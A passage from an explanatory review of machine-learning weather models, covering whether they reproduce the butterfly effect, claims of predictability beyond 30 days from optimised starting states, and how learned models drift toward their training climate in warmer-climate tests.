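The group then looked for the same trade-off in a real weather model, Pangu-Weather, which consists of four separate networks with steps of 24, 6, 3 and 1 hours. Selz and Craig had never run the two shortest-step networks continuously. When Hassanzadeh's group did, tiny errors grew faster as the step became shorter. With the 1-hour network, error growth approached that in ICON, with errors filling the small scales first and then the larger ones. But the range of useful forecasts fell from 9.3 days with the 24-hour network to 2.0 days with the 1-hour network.

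Rounding errors are unlikely to be the main cause. The group ran every network at the same numerical precision on the same kind of chip, and confirmed that runs from identical initial conditions stayed identical. At lower precision, the differences grew noticeably faster, as they did in Selz and Craig's tests.

But the fast growth may not be physical. The errors did not necessarily grow fastest where rain was falling, and at the smallest scales the differences grew past the saturation level. Hassanzadeh and colleagues also left out latitudes beyond 60° because the short-step networks can behave unphysically there. They therefore call the growth "butterfly-like" and do not claim to have found the real butterfly effect.

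The loss of skill may also have a simpler cause, because each pass through a network adds an error. A nine-day forecast takes nine passes through the 24-hour network, while a two-day forecast takes 48 passes through the 1-hour network. According to Selz and Craig, Pangu-Weather becomes less accurate as the step gets shorter, so its short-step networks are meant only to fill the gaps between longer steps. The experiment fits the coarse-graining explanation, but accumulated network errors could produce much the same pattern.

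### Missing scales or imperfect analyses?

According to Hassanzadeh and colleagues, coarse-graining explains both why learned models forecast so well and why they lack the butterfly effect. A physics-based model has to simulate thunderstorms or estimate their effects with a formula, and errors from either method spread to the large-scale flow. A learned model trained on coarse data learns the average effect of thunderstorms on that flow without representing each storm, so it avoids much of this error growth. The group thinks this also helps to explain why about 40 years of data are enough to train these models. An earlier estimate, based on searching the record for closely matching weather, was that about 10³⁰ years would be needed.

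Selz and Craig suspect that the models fail because of the analyses they are trained on. Uncertainty in the starting state makes an analysis differ from the true weather by a thousand times more than the errors in the main test, so the training data contain no example of how a tiny error develops. A network trained to minimise its average error should also give nearly the same forecast for two nearly identical starting states, since both are compatible with the same range of true states. NeuralGCM solves the equations of motion, but its network was trained to match the same analyses, which would explain why it failed too.

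Experiments with PlaSim and Lorenz's 1996 system provide evidence that networks can fail to reproduce the growth of tiny errors even without analysis errors in their training data. The data came straight from the equations, yet networks trained on coarse versions of it still failed. Analysis errors might still be enough to cause the failure on their own, and ERA5 is both coarse and affected by them.

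The PlaSim results also show that a coarse grid does not fully explain why the networks fail to reproduce the effect, because PlaSim's equations produce it on the same horizontal grid the networks trained on. The networks lacked the model's 20-minute time step and some of its variables. Hassanzadeh's group trained PlaSim networks only with steps of 6 and 24 hours, so a network with a much shorter step and the model's full set of variables would be a useful next test.

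The researchers could separate the two explanations with little computation by adding errors like those in a weather analysis to the complete data from Lorenz's 1996 system. Simple random noise would not be enough, because each real analysis inherits errors from an earlier forecast. Instead, they could generate imperfect observations of the system, combine them with short forecasts as weather centres do, and train a network on the result. If the network lost the fast error growth, analysis errors alone would be enough to remove it. If it kept the growth, coarse-graining would be the better explanation.

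Selz and Craig expect that training on a kilometre-scale reanalysis with short time steps would probably not restore the effect for the real atmosphere, because the reanalysis's starting states would still contain large errors. If coarse-graining is the main cause, however, such training should restore at least some of the effect. Training on one long, error-free simulation from a kilometre-scale model would not distinguish the two explanations, since it could succeed under either, and Selz and Craig doubt that a long enough run is feasible.

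### Does the gap matter?

For daily forecasting, the missing effect probably matters little on average. Today's starting errors are about ten times too large for growth from thunderstorms to dominate, and learned models handle the growth of errors that size fairly well. Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the missing effect harms operational forecasts, but they say it could matter in rare situations, such as heavy thunderstorms over North America or a tropical cyclone turning into a midlatitude storm, when small-scale errors may affect the weather far downstream. They did not test those cases separately.

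Hassanzadeh and colleagues ask whether forecasters should want models to reproduce the growth of tiny errors if doing so makes forecasts less accurate. Many physics-based models already leave out sound waves, which take a lot of computation and have little influence on the weather. The group acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect, because the small scales that coarse-graining removes do affect the weather. Ensembles for forecasts several weeks ahead depend on realistic error growth, so a model that is accurate for a single week could still give poor estimates of uncertainty at longer range.

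The gap matters much more for estimates of the intrinsic limit. NeuralGCM implies a limit of about 17 days when run on a GPU and no limit on a CPU, while GraphCast implies 15 days on a GPU and 17 on a CPU. These differences come from the hardware, so none of the figures measures the atmosphere's limit. Selz and Craig conclude that physics-based models are more reliable for estimating it.

Slow error growth inside a network does not mean that it can forecast real weather further ahead. Two atmospheres could be identical on the network's grid but differ in a few thunderstorm cells. After two or three weeks their weather would be unrelated, but a deterministic network would give the same forecast for both, and that forecast could not be right for both, however slowly errors grew inside the network.

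The same problem affects *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025), which reports skill to at least 33 days after adjusting GraphCast's starting states to fit the weather that followed. A later paper, *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026), reports that such starting states cut GraphCast's ten-day error by 86% on average but Pangu-Weather's by at most 21%.

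Learned models therefore cannot yet show whether warming changes the intrinsic limit. They may still help compare how errors of today's size grow in different periods, if the weather stays close to what they trained on.

One remedy would be to train a network on ensembles that a physics-based model ran from almost identical initial conditions. Selz and Craig suggest scoring the network with the CRPS, so that its spread has to match the ensemble's. But the network would probably work only for initial errors of the size it was trained on. It would also reproduce the physics-based model's error growth, including any mistakes in how that model simulates thunderstorms. The network could make twin experiments faster, but the evidence for the predictability limit would still come from the physics-based model.

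## Optimised starting states: the claim of skill beyond 30 days

Research with learned models has also challenged the two-week limit. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Trent Vonich and Gregory Hakim of the University of Washington adjusted GraphCast's starting states until its forecasts followed the real weather for about a month. They argue that large-scale weather is probably predictable for at least that long. But they needed data on the weather that followed each start to find these adjustments, and their later work suggests that much of the gain came from compensating for faults in GraphCast.

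### Tracing an error back to the starting state

A neural network is a long chain of simple calculations, so software can work out how a small change in any input would change the output. Developers use this technique, called backpropagation, to adjust a network's weights during training. The two researchers left GraphCast's weights alone and adjusted its input instead. For each start time they followed these steps:

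1. Run GraphCast for two days from the ERA5 state.
2. Compare the forecast with ERA5 every six hours, and combine the errors in all variables, heights and places into one weighted mean squared error, the loss L.
3. Calculate the gradient of L, which shows how much L would rise or fall if each number in the starting state changed slightly.
4. Change each number a little in the direction that lowers L, then repeat from step 1, about 100 times in all.
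5. Lengthen the forecast by three days and continue from the improved starting state, until the forecast covers 14 or 32 days.

In its simplest form, the change in step 4 is

new x = x − η × ∂L/∂x

where x is the starting state and η sets the size of the step. GraphCast takes two states six hours apart as input, so the procedure can change about 10.8 million numbers.

Fitting over two days gives forecast errors time to become distinct from the errors in ERA5. Fitting a whole month at once would be much harder, because at long lead times the loss depends very irregularly on the starting state and the search can get stuck. The graphics processor's memory set the 32-day maximum, and each start took about four hours to compute.

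Meteorologists have long traced errors backwards with adjoint models, such as the one Lloveras and colleagues used to find the most damaging starting error for a cyclone. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate* that adjoints of physics-based models take a lot of work to build and maintain, whereas neural networks provide gradients automatically.

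### A month of skill

*Exploring the Limit of Atmospheric Predictability with Machine Learning Models* (Hakim, Vonich and Snyder, 2025) describes the first test case, the Pacific Northwest heatwave of June 2021, which killed more than 1,400 people and reached 49.6 °C in Lytton, British Columbia. Vonich and Hakim (2024) had cut the error of a ten-day forecast of this heatwave by 85%, but the improvement disappeared about 22.5 days into the forecast.

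The larger study covered starts at midnight and noon UTC on every day of 2020, a year outside GraphCast's training data. It used a version of GraphCast with a one-degree grid (about 110 km), so its results apply only to large weather systems. Long windows require very fine adjustments to the starting state, so the researchers repeated some of the starts in double precision, which stores numbers to about 16 significant digits instead of 7.

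| | All 732 starts | Every sixth day, 61 starts |
|---|---|---|
| Longest window fitted | 14 days | 32 days |
| Precision | Single | Double |
| Main result | 86% less squared error at ten days (range 77% to 91%) | ACC of the 500 hPa height above 0.6 until day 27.5 |
| Where the gain ends | Around day 30 | Detectable in the ACC until day 33; error matches the ordinary forecast's around day 37 |

An 86% cut in squared error reduces the typical size of the error by about 63%. Forecasts improved for every start. With the longer window, an optimised forecast was about as accurate on day 15 as an ordinary GraphCast forecast on day 5. The figures of 27.5 and 33 days are for the 500 hPa height, which had the best results. The 33-day figure is the point at which the ACC fell to 0.32, about half the usual threshold of useful skill.

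All 27.5 days of useful skill lie inside the 32-day window, so the procedure had already fitted the weather on each of those days. The 14-day fits are a slightly stronger test, because they kept an advantage over ordinary forecasts on days the procedure had not used. But a forecast that has tracked the real weather closely until day 14 is much like a fresh forecast started that day, and should stay skilful for another week or more even if the two-week limit holds.

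Blurring does not explain the results. The optimised forecasts had much lower values of Bonavita and Geer's information error for height, temperature, wind and humidity. Their highs and lows were about as strong as ERA5's for most variables. After 25 to 30 days the highs and lows became too strong, probably because GraphCast becomes unstable in very long runs.

The researchers also repeated the procedure for 12 starts using MERRA-2, NASA's reanalysis, both to start the forecasts and to check them. Errors fell by as much as with ERA5 or slightly more, so the gain does not depend on scoring GraphCast against the data it trained on.

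### Why forecasters cannot use the method

The procedure needs data on the following weeks' weather, which aren't available when a forecast starts. The study shows that a starting state exists from which GraphCast can follow the real weather, but finding such a state in real time remains an open question, according to the study. Hakim and colleagues consider reanalysis a compelling use for the method, since the later weather is already known, but call its use in forecasting "less clear".

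Forecasters could still benefit if the corrections were similar from one start to the next. On average, the corrections strengthened the Hadley circulation, in which air rises near the equator and sinks in the subtropics. Weather balloon measurements suggest that part of this circulation is too weak in ERA5, so some of the average correction probably fixes a real error. But adding the average correction to every start lowered the loss by only 1 to 2%. Nearly all of the gain came from adjustments specific to each start, and for temperature and wind, these were mostly different for starts a day or two apart.

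Another option would be to start the model two weeks ago and adjust that starting state until the run matches the observations up to now. Weather centres already do this with 4D-Var, over windows of several hours. Vonich and Hakim cite work from 1998 showing that with much longer windows, model errors eventually worsen both the estimated state and the forecast.

The required precision is also far beyond any observing system. In a twin experiment with GraphCast, small random differences in the starting height first shrank, then doubled about once a day from day 3. At that rate, a difference doubles 27 times between day 3 and day 30, growing by a factor of about 130 million. To stay below the saturation level of 133 m until day 30, it can be no larger than about a thousandth of a millimetre on day 3.

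Errors in the optimised forecasts grew much more slowly, doubling every 5.8 days. The optimisation probably removed the fastest-growing kinds of error, which random noise always contains. The researchers warn against treating 5.8 days as the atmosphere's own error-doubling time.

### Correcting the start or correcting the model

An adjusted starting state can improve a forecast without being closer to the real weather. Suppose a quantity starts at 1.0 and doubles each day, reaching 4.0 after two days. A faulty model multiplies it by 2.2 each day and forecasts 4.84. Lowering the start to 0.83 corrects this model's forecast, although the start is now wrong. The same change worsens the forecast of another model, which multiplies by 1.9 each day, from 3.6 to 3.0.

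Testing the optimised states in another model can therefore help distinguish the two kinds of correction. In the 2021 heatwave, the states improved Pangu-Weather's forecast about as much as GraphCast's, and the researchers concluded that model error was not critical. The larger sample did not support this. On day 4, the states reduced GraphCast's loss by 62% on average but Pangu-Weather's by only 21%, its largest gain at any lead time. They made some of Pangu-Weather's forecasts worse.

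The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Pangu-Weather, which accepts only one of the two optimised states and has no input for vertical wind. It also runs on a finer grid, so the researchers had to interpolate the states. These differences would reduce the benefit even if every correction were real.

Forecasters had the same problem long before neural networks. In the 1990s they used adjoint models to find the change in the starting state that would most reduce the error of a two-day forecast. According to Vonich and Hakim, Isaksen and colleagues showed in 2005 that such changes are not a reliable guide to errors in the analysis. Different ways of measuring forecast error led to very different changes that worked about equally well, and the changes often made the first 12 hours of the forecast worse.

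### Adjusting the model as well

In November 2026 Vonich and Hakim tried to separate the two kinds of error by letting the procedure change GraphCast's weights too. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a technique from language models that describes a change to a large table of weights with relatively few numbers. For example, if the change to a table of 1,000 rows and 500 columns is the product of one column of 1,000 numbers and one row of 500, the procedure has to find only 1,500 numbers instead of 500,000. They tested 36 starts in 2017 and fitted windows of up to ten days.

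The first experiment kept the ERA5 starting state and adjusted only the weights, separately for each start. Changing 90,112 numbers cut the day-10 error by 86%, about as much as optimising the starting state did. Changing only 1,536 numbers, equal to 0.004% of GraphCast's weight count, cut it by 71%. If a tiny change to the model works nearly as well as a new starting state, the improvement cannot show whether the model or the original starting state was wrong.

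Vonich and Hakim also adjusted the weights and the starting state together, at 11 settings that ranged from changing almost only the weights to changing almost only the starting state. The average error in the 500 hPa height over ten days fell by 74 to 80% at every setting, so a good fit to the weather is little help in deciding how to divide the correction between the two.

They then used Pangu-Weather as a referee. In each round, the procedure proposed a change to the starting state and a change to the weights, and Pangu-Weather ran for ten days from the altered state:

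- If both models' forecasts improved, the procedure kept the change to the starting state.
- If only GraphCast's improved, it rejected that change and kept the change to the weights.
- Otherwise, it kept neither.

The table shows how much the average error in the 500 hPa height fell over the first ten days, compared with forecasts from ERA5.

| | Without the referee | With the referee |
|---|---|---|
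| GraphCast, new starting state only | 79% | 31% |
| Pangu-Weather, same starting state | 14% | 21% |
| Gap between the models, from unrounded figures | 64 points | 10 points |
| GraphCast, new starting state and new weights | Not applicable | 75% |

The gap narrowed mainly because GraphCast's gain from the new starting state fell by 48 points, while Pangu-Weather's rose by 7. Most of GraphCast's original gain therefore came from changes that did not help Pangu-Weather. When the procedure could put those changes into the weights, GraphCast recovered nearly all of its accuracy. This suggests that the optimised states in the earlier study also contained a large correction for GraphCast's faults.

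The size of that correction is uncertain. The check against Pangu-Weather may have rejected real improvements that Pangu-Weather could not use, in which case 31% is too low. It may also have accepted changes that fit errors the two models share, since both were trained on ERA5 and scored against it, in which case 31% is too high. The 21% figure for Pangu-Weather is not independent evidence either, because the procedure kept only changes that lowered Pangu-Weather's error. Without the check, stopping the optimisation early gave Pangu-Weather a better starting state on half of the dates.

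When GraphCast started from the original ERA5 states, the new weights improved its forecasts by 7% on the first day but made them 9% worse on day 5. The weights work well only with the starting states that the procedure found alongside them. This may be a sign of overfitting, meaning that the weights match one particular stretch of weather and would not help with another.

In a final experiment, Vonich and Hakim fitted a separate change to the weights for each day of the forecast. This cut the loss over ten days by 87%, compared with 79% for changing only the starting state. The more freedom the procedure has, the better it can match a known sequence of weather, whether or not the corrections are physically real. Vonich and Hakim now doubt their earlier view that the 30-day result is evidence of a longer predictability limit. They use "shadowing" to mean a model run that stays close to the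 real weather, and ask, "Where does meaningful shadowing end and overfitting begin?" The referee experiment covered only ten days, so it is unknown how long the gain shared by both models would last.

### Two definitions of predictability

The classical limit of two to three weeks is the time two nearly identical atmospheric states take to become unrelated. The 2020 study instead defines the limit as the lead time beyond which adjusting the starting state no longer reduces the forecast error.

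These definitions can give opposite answers for the same system. In Judt's experiment, the slightly disturbed copy lost all resemblance to the original run after 17 days, but an undisturbed copy would have matched it exactly for all 20 days. The classical limit is 17 days, but the other definition gives no limit, because a perfect starting state exists. Finding a starting state that gives a good forecast for one particular month is therefore compatible with the butterfly effect.

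A better argument for a longer limit rests on what GraphCast leaves out. Real thunderstorms disturbed the large-scale flow throughout 2020, and GraphCast's grid is far too coarse to represent them. If those disturbances quickly scrambled the large-scale flow, it would be surprising for a coarse model to follow it for a month, whatever the starting state. The researchers conclude that small-scale errors may affect large scales only weakly, so the lack of a butterfly effect in learned models may not be a defect.

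But the procedure may have built the effects of later thunderstorms into the starting state. Because differences in GraphCast grow exponentially, a tiny change at the start can shift its large-scale flow two weeks later as much as real storms shifted the flow of the atmosphere. The procedure uses the known outcome to adjust millions of numbers, so it can search for a change that produces the right shift. GraphCast would then follow the real weather even if that weather was unpredictable.

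A model is easier to steer in this way if its small-scale errors do not grow quickly. If differences double every day, each extra decimal digit of precision in the starting state extends control over the forecast by about 3.3 days. In a model that simulates thunderstorms, tiny differences can double in less than an hour, so an extra digit adds only a few hours. The switch from single to double precision therefore helped GraphCast much more than it would help such a model.

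The researchers considered a related worry, that the optimised states resemble adversarial examples, in which changes to a few pixels make a network misclassify an image. They point out that their procedure reduces errors instead of increasing them, and that ten times as many rounds brought no appreciable further gain. The average corrections also make physical sense. This is good evidence that the corrections are more than noise, but it does not rule out that they contain information about later weather.

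### Published responses

Few researchers have responded in print so far, and those who have did so mostly in passing. Selz and Craig, who trust physics-based models more on this question, cite the work as an alternative view. Beucler and colleagues limit the finding to predictability "within AI models" and say that gradients do not remove the limits set by chaos.

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for RWE's energy trading arm, are more favourable to the method. Their paper, *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen*, uses it in a theorem on extending predictability. They still accept that day-to-day weather forecasts have a limit that no network design can remove, and they expect skill beyond about 14 days to come from slower influences such as sea temperature and soil moisture.

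A twin experiment could test the claim. Researchers could run a kilometre-scale physics-based model twice from almost identical states, so that the weather in the two runs is unrelated after two or three weeks, and then optimise a GraphCast starting state for each run. If GraphCast could match both runs for a month, matching the real weather for a month would not be evidence against the two-week limit. If its forecasts of both runs failed at about the time the runs diverged, its success with the real atmosphere would be much harder to dismiss.

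## Warmer-climate tests: learned models outside the conditions they were trained on

Learned models train on the weather of the past few decades but must forecast in a warming climate. When experiments start them from warmer or colder climates, they still predict day-to-day weather well, but the temperatures they forecast often drift towards those of the training years. Nobody appears to have tested whether a learned weather ensemble would still have the right spread in a much warmer atmosphere.

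### Why a network drifts towards its training years

The early global models trained on ERA5 data from 1979 to between 2015 and 2018, so the middle of their training period falls in the late 1990s. A simple rule shows how this can pull a forecast backwards. Suppose the July norm at some place was 25 °C in the training years, and on average 80% of any departure from the norm lasted until the next day. A network trained on squared error would learn

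tomorrow = 25 + 0.8 × (today − 25)

This is the best possible rule for that climate, in which 27 °C was unusually warm and the warmth usually faded. If the normal temperature rises to 27 °C, such a day is ordinary, but the network still forecasts 26.6 °C for the next day. When it feeds its own output back in, its forecast falls to 25.7 °C after five days, losing two thirds of the warming. Real networks take in the state of the whole atmosphere and drift much more slowly.

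Missing inputs can add to the problem. Many learned weather models receive no information about sea ice, soil moisture or carbon dioxide, so they must infer their effects from the atmosphere, using relationships that held in the past. Gavin (2026), in the RealClimate post *AI and climate modeling update*, explains that such networks learn correlations rather than physics. For example, they learn that tomorrow usually resembles today, so they predict too little warming when an experimenter suddenly raises the ocean temperature.

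The equations in a physics-based model contain no climate norm. Conservation of energy and the ideal gas law hold at both 25 °C and 27 °C. But developers tune the parametrisations, such as those for clouds, to today's climate, and Beucler and colleagues point out that nobody can verify physics-based models against a climate that has not been observed. Projections from these models also differ in how much the planet will warm. A physics-based model can therefore be wrong about a warmer climate, but its errors are not necessarily biased towards the climate of the 1990s.

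### Forecasts from 1955, 2023 and 2049

Rackow, Koldunov and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of AI-based weather forecasts in a changing climate*, tested Pangu-Weather, GraphCast and an early version of the AIFS without retraining them. They ran a ten-day forecast from every day of three years:

- For 1955, which was about 1.4 °C colder than 2023, the starting states came from ERA5.
- For 2023, they came from ECMWF's operational analysis.
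- For 2049, they came from a climate simulation with a 9 km version of the IFS coupled to an ocean model. That year was about 1.5 °C warmer than 2023 and 2.9 °C warmer than pre-industrial times.

The table shows how far the global average temperature near the ground drifted from the reference data over ten days. Some entries are the group's daily rates multiplied by ten.

| Start year | AIFS | GraphCast | Pangu-Weather |
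|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | +0.3 °C | +0.3 °C | −0.3 °C |
| 2023 | Close to zero | Close to zero | −0.3 °C |
| 2049 | −0.4 °C | Close to zero | −0.7 °C |

The AIFS warmed the colder climate and cooled the warmer one, as expected if it was drifting towards the climate of its training years. In ten days it lost about a quarter of the warming between 2023 and 2049. GraphCast's result for 2049 looks better than it is, because the model cooled the land and warmed the tropical oceans by amounts that cancelled out.

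Pangu-Weather cooled in all three climates, so only part of its drift in 2049 comes from the warmer start. Subtracting the 0.3 °C it lost in 2023 leaves 0.4 °C, the same as the AIFS. *Language-model agents map and edit the weights of climate emulators* (2026) found the same general cooling, at 0.034 °C a day. The cooling was faster when Pangu-Weather started from its own forecast than from ERA5 for the same time, which suggests that the error compounds. Changing only the weights for surface temperature cut the average bias after 60 days from −2.09 to −0.78 °C. The paper's 24 test dates all fell within the training years, so this cooling is a flaw in the model, not an effect of climate change.

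The drift over land in 2049 was strongest roughly where the simulated climate had changed most since 2023. All three models also forecast cooling over the Weddell Sea, off Antarctica, where the simulation had lost sea ice. The models had no information about the ice, so their forecasts returned to temperatures typical of an ice-covered sea.

Rackow and colleagues found that the temperature forecasts for 2049 had about the same RMSE as those for 2023. They concluded that the dynamics of day-to-day weather may not change fundamentally with warming. This is good evidence that learned models still work in a climate 1.5 °C warmer, but RMSE is a poor way to detect drift. If a forecast's other errors came to 2.5 °C, a bias of 0.4 °C would raise the RMSE to only 2.53 °C.

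The result is also too coarse to show whether the predictability limit moves. Scher and Messori's eight-hour gain, for example, would be hard to see in a comparison of two single years with different reference data. The 2049 forecasts may also have had an advantage, because both the simulation and some of the data used to fine-tune the AIFS and GraphCast came from the IFS. Over the first two days, the AIFS had a lower RMSE in 2049 than in 2023, and Rackow and colleagues tentatively attribute this to the shared IFS origin. The cold bias is more robust, because when they started forecasts from several years of the same climate simulation, it was strong only in 2049.

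### Recent winters that came out too cold

The climate has already warmed enough since the training years to test for the same problem in real forecasts. Landsberg and Barnes (2025), in *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate*, compared land temperatures forecast by Pangu-Weather and FourCastNet with those in ERA5. They covered the five northern winters from December 2020 to February 2025 and excluded Antarctica and Greenland.

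| Model | Average bias, 2 days ahead | Average bias, 9 days ahead | Hottest 10%, 9 days ahead | Coldest 10%, 9 days ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FourCastNet | −0.35 °C | −0.45 °C | −0.91 °C | Close to zero |
| Pangu-Weather | −0.26 °C | −0.07 °C | −0.34 °C | +0.12 °C |

To express the bias in years, they looked for the five-year span of ERA5 that best matched the forecasts. The predicted winters looked like those of 15 to 20 years earlier, and 20 to 25 years earlier in the eastern United States.

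These dates make small biases look large. If winters over land warm by 0.3 °C per decade, a bias of 0.45 °C corresponds to 15 years, but Pangu-Weather's nine-day bias of 0.07 °C corresponds to about two. Pangu-Weather's bias also shrank between day 2 and day 9, whereas a drift towards the training climate should grow. Part of the bias may come from the starting states, which were analyses from the US Global Forecast System, because any difference between those analyses and ERA5 would count as a forecast error.

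Landsberg and Barnes attribute the larger bias on hot days to a shortage of examples. In the training data, days as cold as the coldest tenth of recent days were two to three times as common as days as hot as the hottest tenth. Blurring could produce the same pattern, because a smooth forecast has a narrower range of temperatures, which makes its hottest days too cool and its coldest days too warm. For FourCastNet, an overall cooling of 0.45 °C combined with a narrowing of 0.45 °C at each end would give biases of −0.90 °C on the hottest days and zero on the coldest, almost exactly what they found. Blurring would not explain the overall cold bias, but the difference between hot and cold days is weak evidence for their explanation.

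ACE2, a network from the Allen Institute for AI that simulates decades of climate from given ocean temperatures, had a cold bias of −0.35 °C when tested on the years 1996 to 2010. The bias appeared even though ACE2 receives the carbon dioxide concentration as an input and the test years lay between two parts of its training period. It was largest in the regions and seasons that have warmed most.

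### Eight models and a warmer ocean

The AI Model Intercomparison Project (AIMIP) tests such climate simulations more systematically. *AIMIP Phase 1* (Henn, Bretherton and colleagues, 2026) compared eight models from six groups. Each model trained on ERA5 up to 2014, then simulated the atmosphere from late 1978 to 2024 using observed ocean temperatures and sea ice. The last ten years were the test period. The rules excluded carbon dioxide as an input because it rises so steadily that a network can infer the date from it and memorise when past events happened.

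Each group could also repeat the simulation with sea surface temperatures raised by 2 °C or 4 °C everywhere. No observations exist to check these runs, but physics-based models consistently predict more warming over land than over the ocean. One of these models, CM4, served as a comparison. Its atmospheric component, AM4, is the model Sheshadri's group used to study error growth.

| Learned model | Warming in 2015–2024 | Temperature when every sea is warmer |
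|---|---|---|
| NeuralGCM (two versions) | Captured fairly well | Close to CM4 |
| DLESyM | Captured fairly well | Close to CM4 |
| ArchesWeather and ArchesWeatherGen | Captured fairly well | Warms, but without the extra warming over land |
| ACE2.1-ERA5 | Underestimated | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling over land |
| cBottle-1.3 | Underestimated | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling over land |
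| MD-1.5 | Underestimated | Too little warming over the ocean, cooling over land |

Most of the models matched ERA5's average climate better than CM4 did, but a good match to the past guarantees little about how a model will respond to warming. The three that underestimated recent warming were also the three that cooled the land when the ocean warmed. With so few models this may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a model's record on the latest decade is a useful warning sign of errors in a warmer climate. DLESyM had a slight advantage on that decade because its training data ran to mid-2016.

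Some of the differences might come from how the models fill in ocean temperature over land. Several use a constant value, which stayed the same when the experimenters warmed the sea. Henn and colleagues found that this did not fully explain the results.

The test is also harder than weather forecasting. AIMIP models run freely for 46 years, and the ocean is their main source of information about the changed climate. A weather forecast starts from an analysis that already includes the present warmth, and the model has only about two weeks to drift away from it.

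### Keeping the training data up to date

Forecasters can reduce the problem by training on recent years. If the planet warms by 0.25 °C per decade, a model whose training data ended two years ago has missed only 0.05 °C of warming. But adding a few years to a 40-year record barely changes its average, so developers also fine-tune, training the network further on recent data alone. *Efficient fine-tuning of 37-level GraphCast with the Canadian global deterministic analysis* (2024) adapted GraphCast to Canada's weather analysis with about two years of data. A control version fine-tuned on recent ERA5 data instead also improved forecasts of later weather, so the gain did not come only from matching a new analysis.

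Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Adapting AI Weather Foundation Models to a Changing Climate*, tested continual updating over a much longer period. They trained Microsoft's Aurora model on ERA5 data from 1959 to 1968, then ran it through 1969 to 2022 in date order. Without updates, its errors in near-surface temperature grew as temperatures moved away from those of the 1960s. The updating method kept most of the network fixed. After each forecast, it adjusted a small set of numbers in the parts of the network that most affect forecast error and kept a running map of persistent local errors to subtract from later forecasts.

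Updating cut the mean squared error of six-hour forecasts by 59% for the 500 hPa height and by 9% for temperature about 1.5 km up. These gains may not all come from tracking the climate. Updating also added decades of data to a short ten-year training record, which would help even in a stable climate. In addition, ERA5 changed as satellites arrived in the 1970s, so some of the growing mismatch may reflect better observations.

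Updating a learned model lets it follow changes in the climate but not anticipate them. This is good enough for next week's forecast, but it does not help with heat or rain more extreme than any on record, or with simulations of 2050.

### Training on simulated climates

Physics-based models can supply examples of climates that have not happened yet. In *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2*, Clark, Arcomano and colleagues (2026) trained a version of ACE on 90 years of output from SHiELD, a physics-based model developed at NOAA.

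An earlier version, trained only on simulations of the past, could not separate the effects of carbon dioxide and ocean temperature because the two rose together in its data. When the group held carbon dioxide at its 1979 level but let the ocean warm as observed, that version warmed by only about 0.3 °C from 1980 to 2020, much less than SHiELD did.

The group therefore added simulations of conditions that could not occur on a real planet, with ocean temperature rising by 1 °C a year and carbon dioxide jumping every 30 days to a random value between a quarter and four times a central level. The new network matched SHiELD's average temperature for 2012 to 2020, a period it had not trained on, with almost no bias. With the ocean 4 °C warmer, its pattern of warming differed from SHiELD's by an RMSE of 0.22 °C. A version trained without the added simulations did clearly worse, so the improvement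 did not come only from the newer network design.

This is the best-tested remedy, but the tests show only that the network can copy SHiELD. They don't show whether SHiELD is right about a warmer world, and the network would inherit its biases. For weather forecasting, the network would also need to predict individual days as well as models trained on ERA5 do. Long runs can still fail. In one of four 1,000-year simulations, the water in the stratosphere almost vanished in year 506, and the surface then warmed by 1.6 °C over about eight years.

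### Holding the global average in place

Another approach corrects the forecast while the network is producing it. *WIND* (Aich, Fürst and colleagues, 2026) uses a diffusion model, the same type of network as GenCast, to turn noise into weather maps step by step. At each step, the method can compare a variable's global average with a target value and adjust the maps to bring the average closer to the target, while the network still determines where the heat and moisture go.

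They tested this on Storm Bernd, which caused severe floods in Germany in July 2021. They made the starting state 2 °C warmer and 14% more humid, to match the extra water vapour that warmer air can hold, and ran 50 forecasts of 24 hours each. Peak rainfall was 13.9% higher than in the unaltered storm when the global averages were held fixed, and 7.0% higher when they were not.

The close match to 14% is less impressive than it looks because the method kept supplying the extra moisture that was expected to increase the rain. The unconstrained run lost half the signal, which is the more useful result. It suggests that drift can affect rainfall within a day, long before it would show up clearly in global temperature, but it comes from one storm on a coarse 1.5-degree grid.

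The target is easy to choose for a ten-day forecast because the global average temperature hardly changes in that time apart from its seasonal cycle. But a global target cannot correct errors that cancel in the global average, such as GraphCast's over land and sea in 2049. Separate targets for land and sea might correct these errors, but they would restrict how heat can move between the two.

### Keeping some of the physics

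Beucler and colleagues argue that the physical laws in hybrid models such as NeuralGCM help them handle conditions outside their training data, while the neural networks add accuracy where observations are plentiful. For example, they say today's range of latitudes and altitudes probably includes the snow conditions of a warmer world, so a network can learn them from present-day observations.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Testing NeuralGCM's capability to simulate future heatwaves*, simulated the June 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave in the climate of 2050. NeuralGCM kept the added warmth instead of drifting back towards its training climate. Its results were close to those of a physics-based climate model with today's soil moisture. When its soils had first adjusted to the warmer climate, the physics-based model produced a much hotter heatwave. NeuralGCM missed this extra heat because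 it does not simulate soil and its network learned how land affects the air only from past weather.

The physics in NeuralGCM therefore prevented one kind of error but could not make up for a process missing from the model. NeuralGCM was also among the better models in AIMIP, but so was DLESyM, which has no equations of motion. The evidence that hybrids are more reliable in a warmer climate is promising but limited. Gavin adds that climate models with learned components are still mostly experimental and are progressing more slowly than expected.

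### Would the ensemble spread still be right?

Apart from drift, which affects the average forecast, a change in predictability affects how uncertain the forecast should be. If small errors grow faster in a warmer atmosphere, as Sheshadri's experiments suggest, an ensemble that learned its spread from past weather could underestimate that uncertainty.

If errors double every two days, they grow eightfold in six days. With a 5% higher growth rate, they grow 8.9-fold. An ensemble that kept the old growth rate would then have a spread-skill ratio of 8 ÷ 8.9, or about 0.90, instead of 1. A cold drift would also lower the ratio, because it adds to the forecast error but not to the spread. With a spread of 1.5 °C and no other fault, a bias of 0.4 °C would lower the ratio to 0.97.

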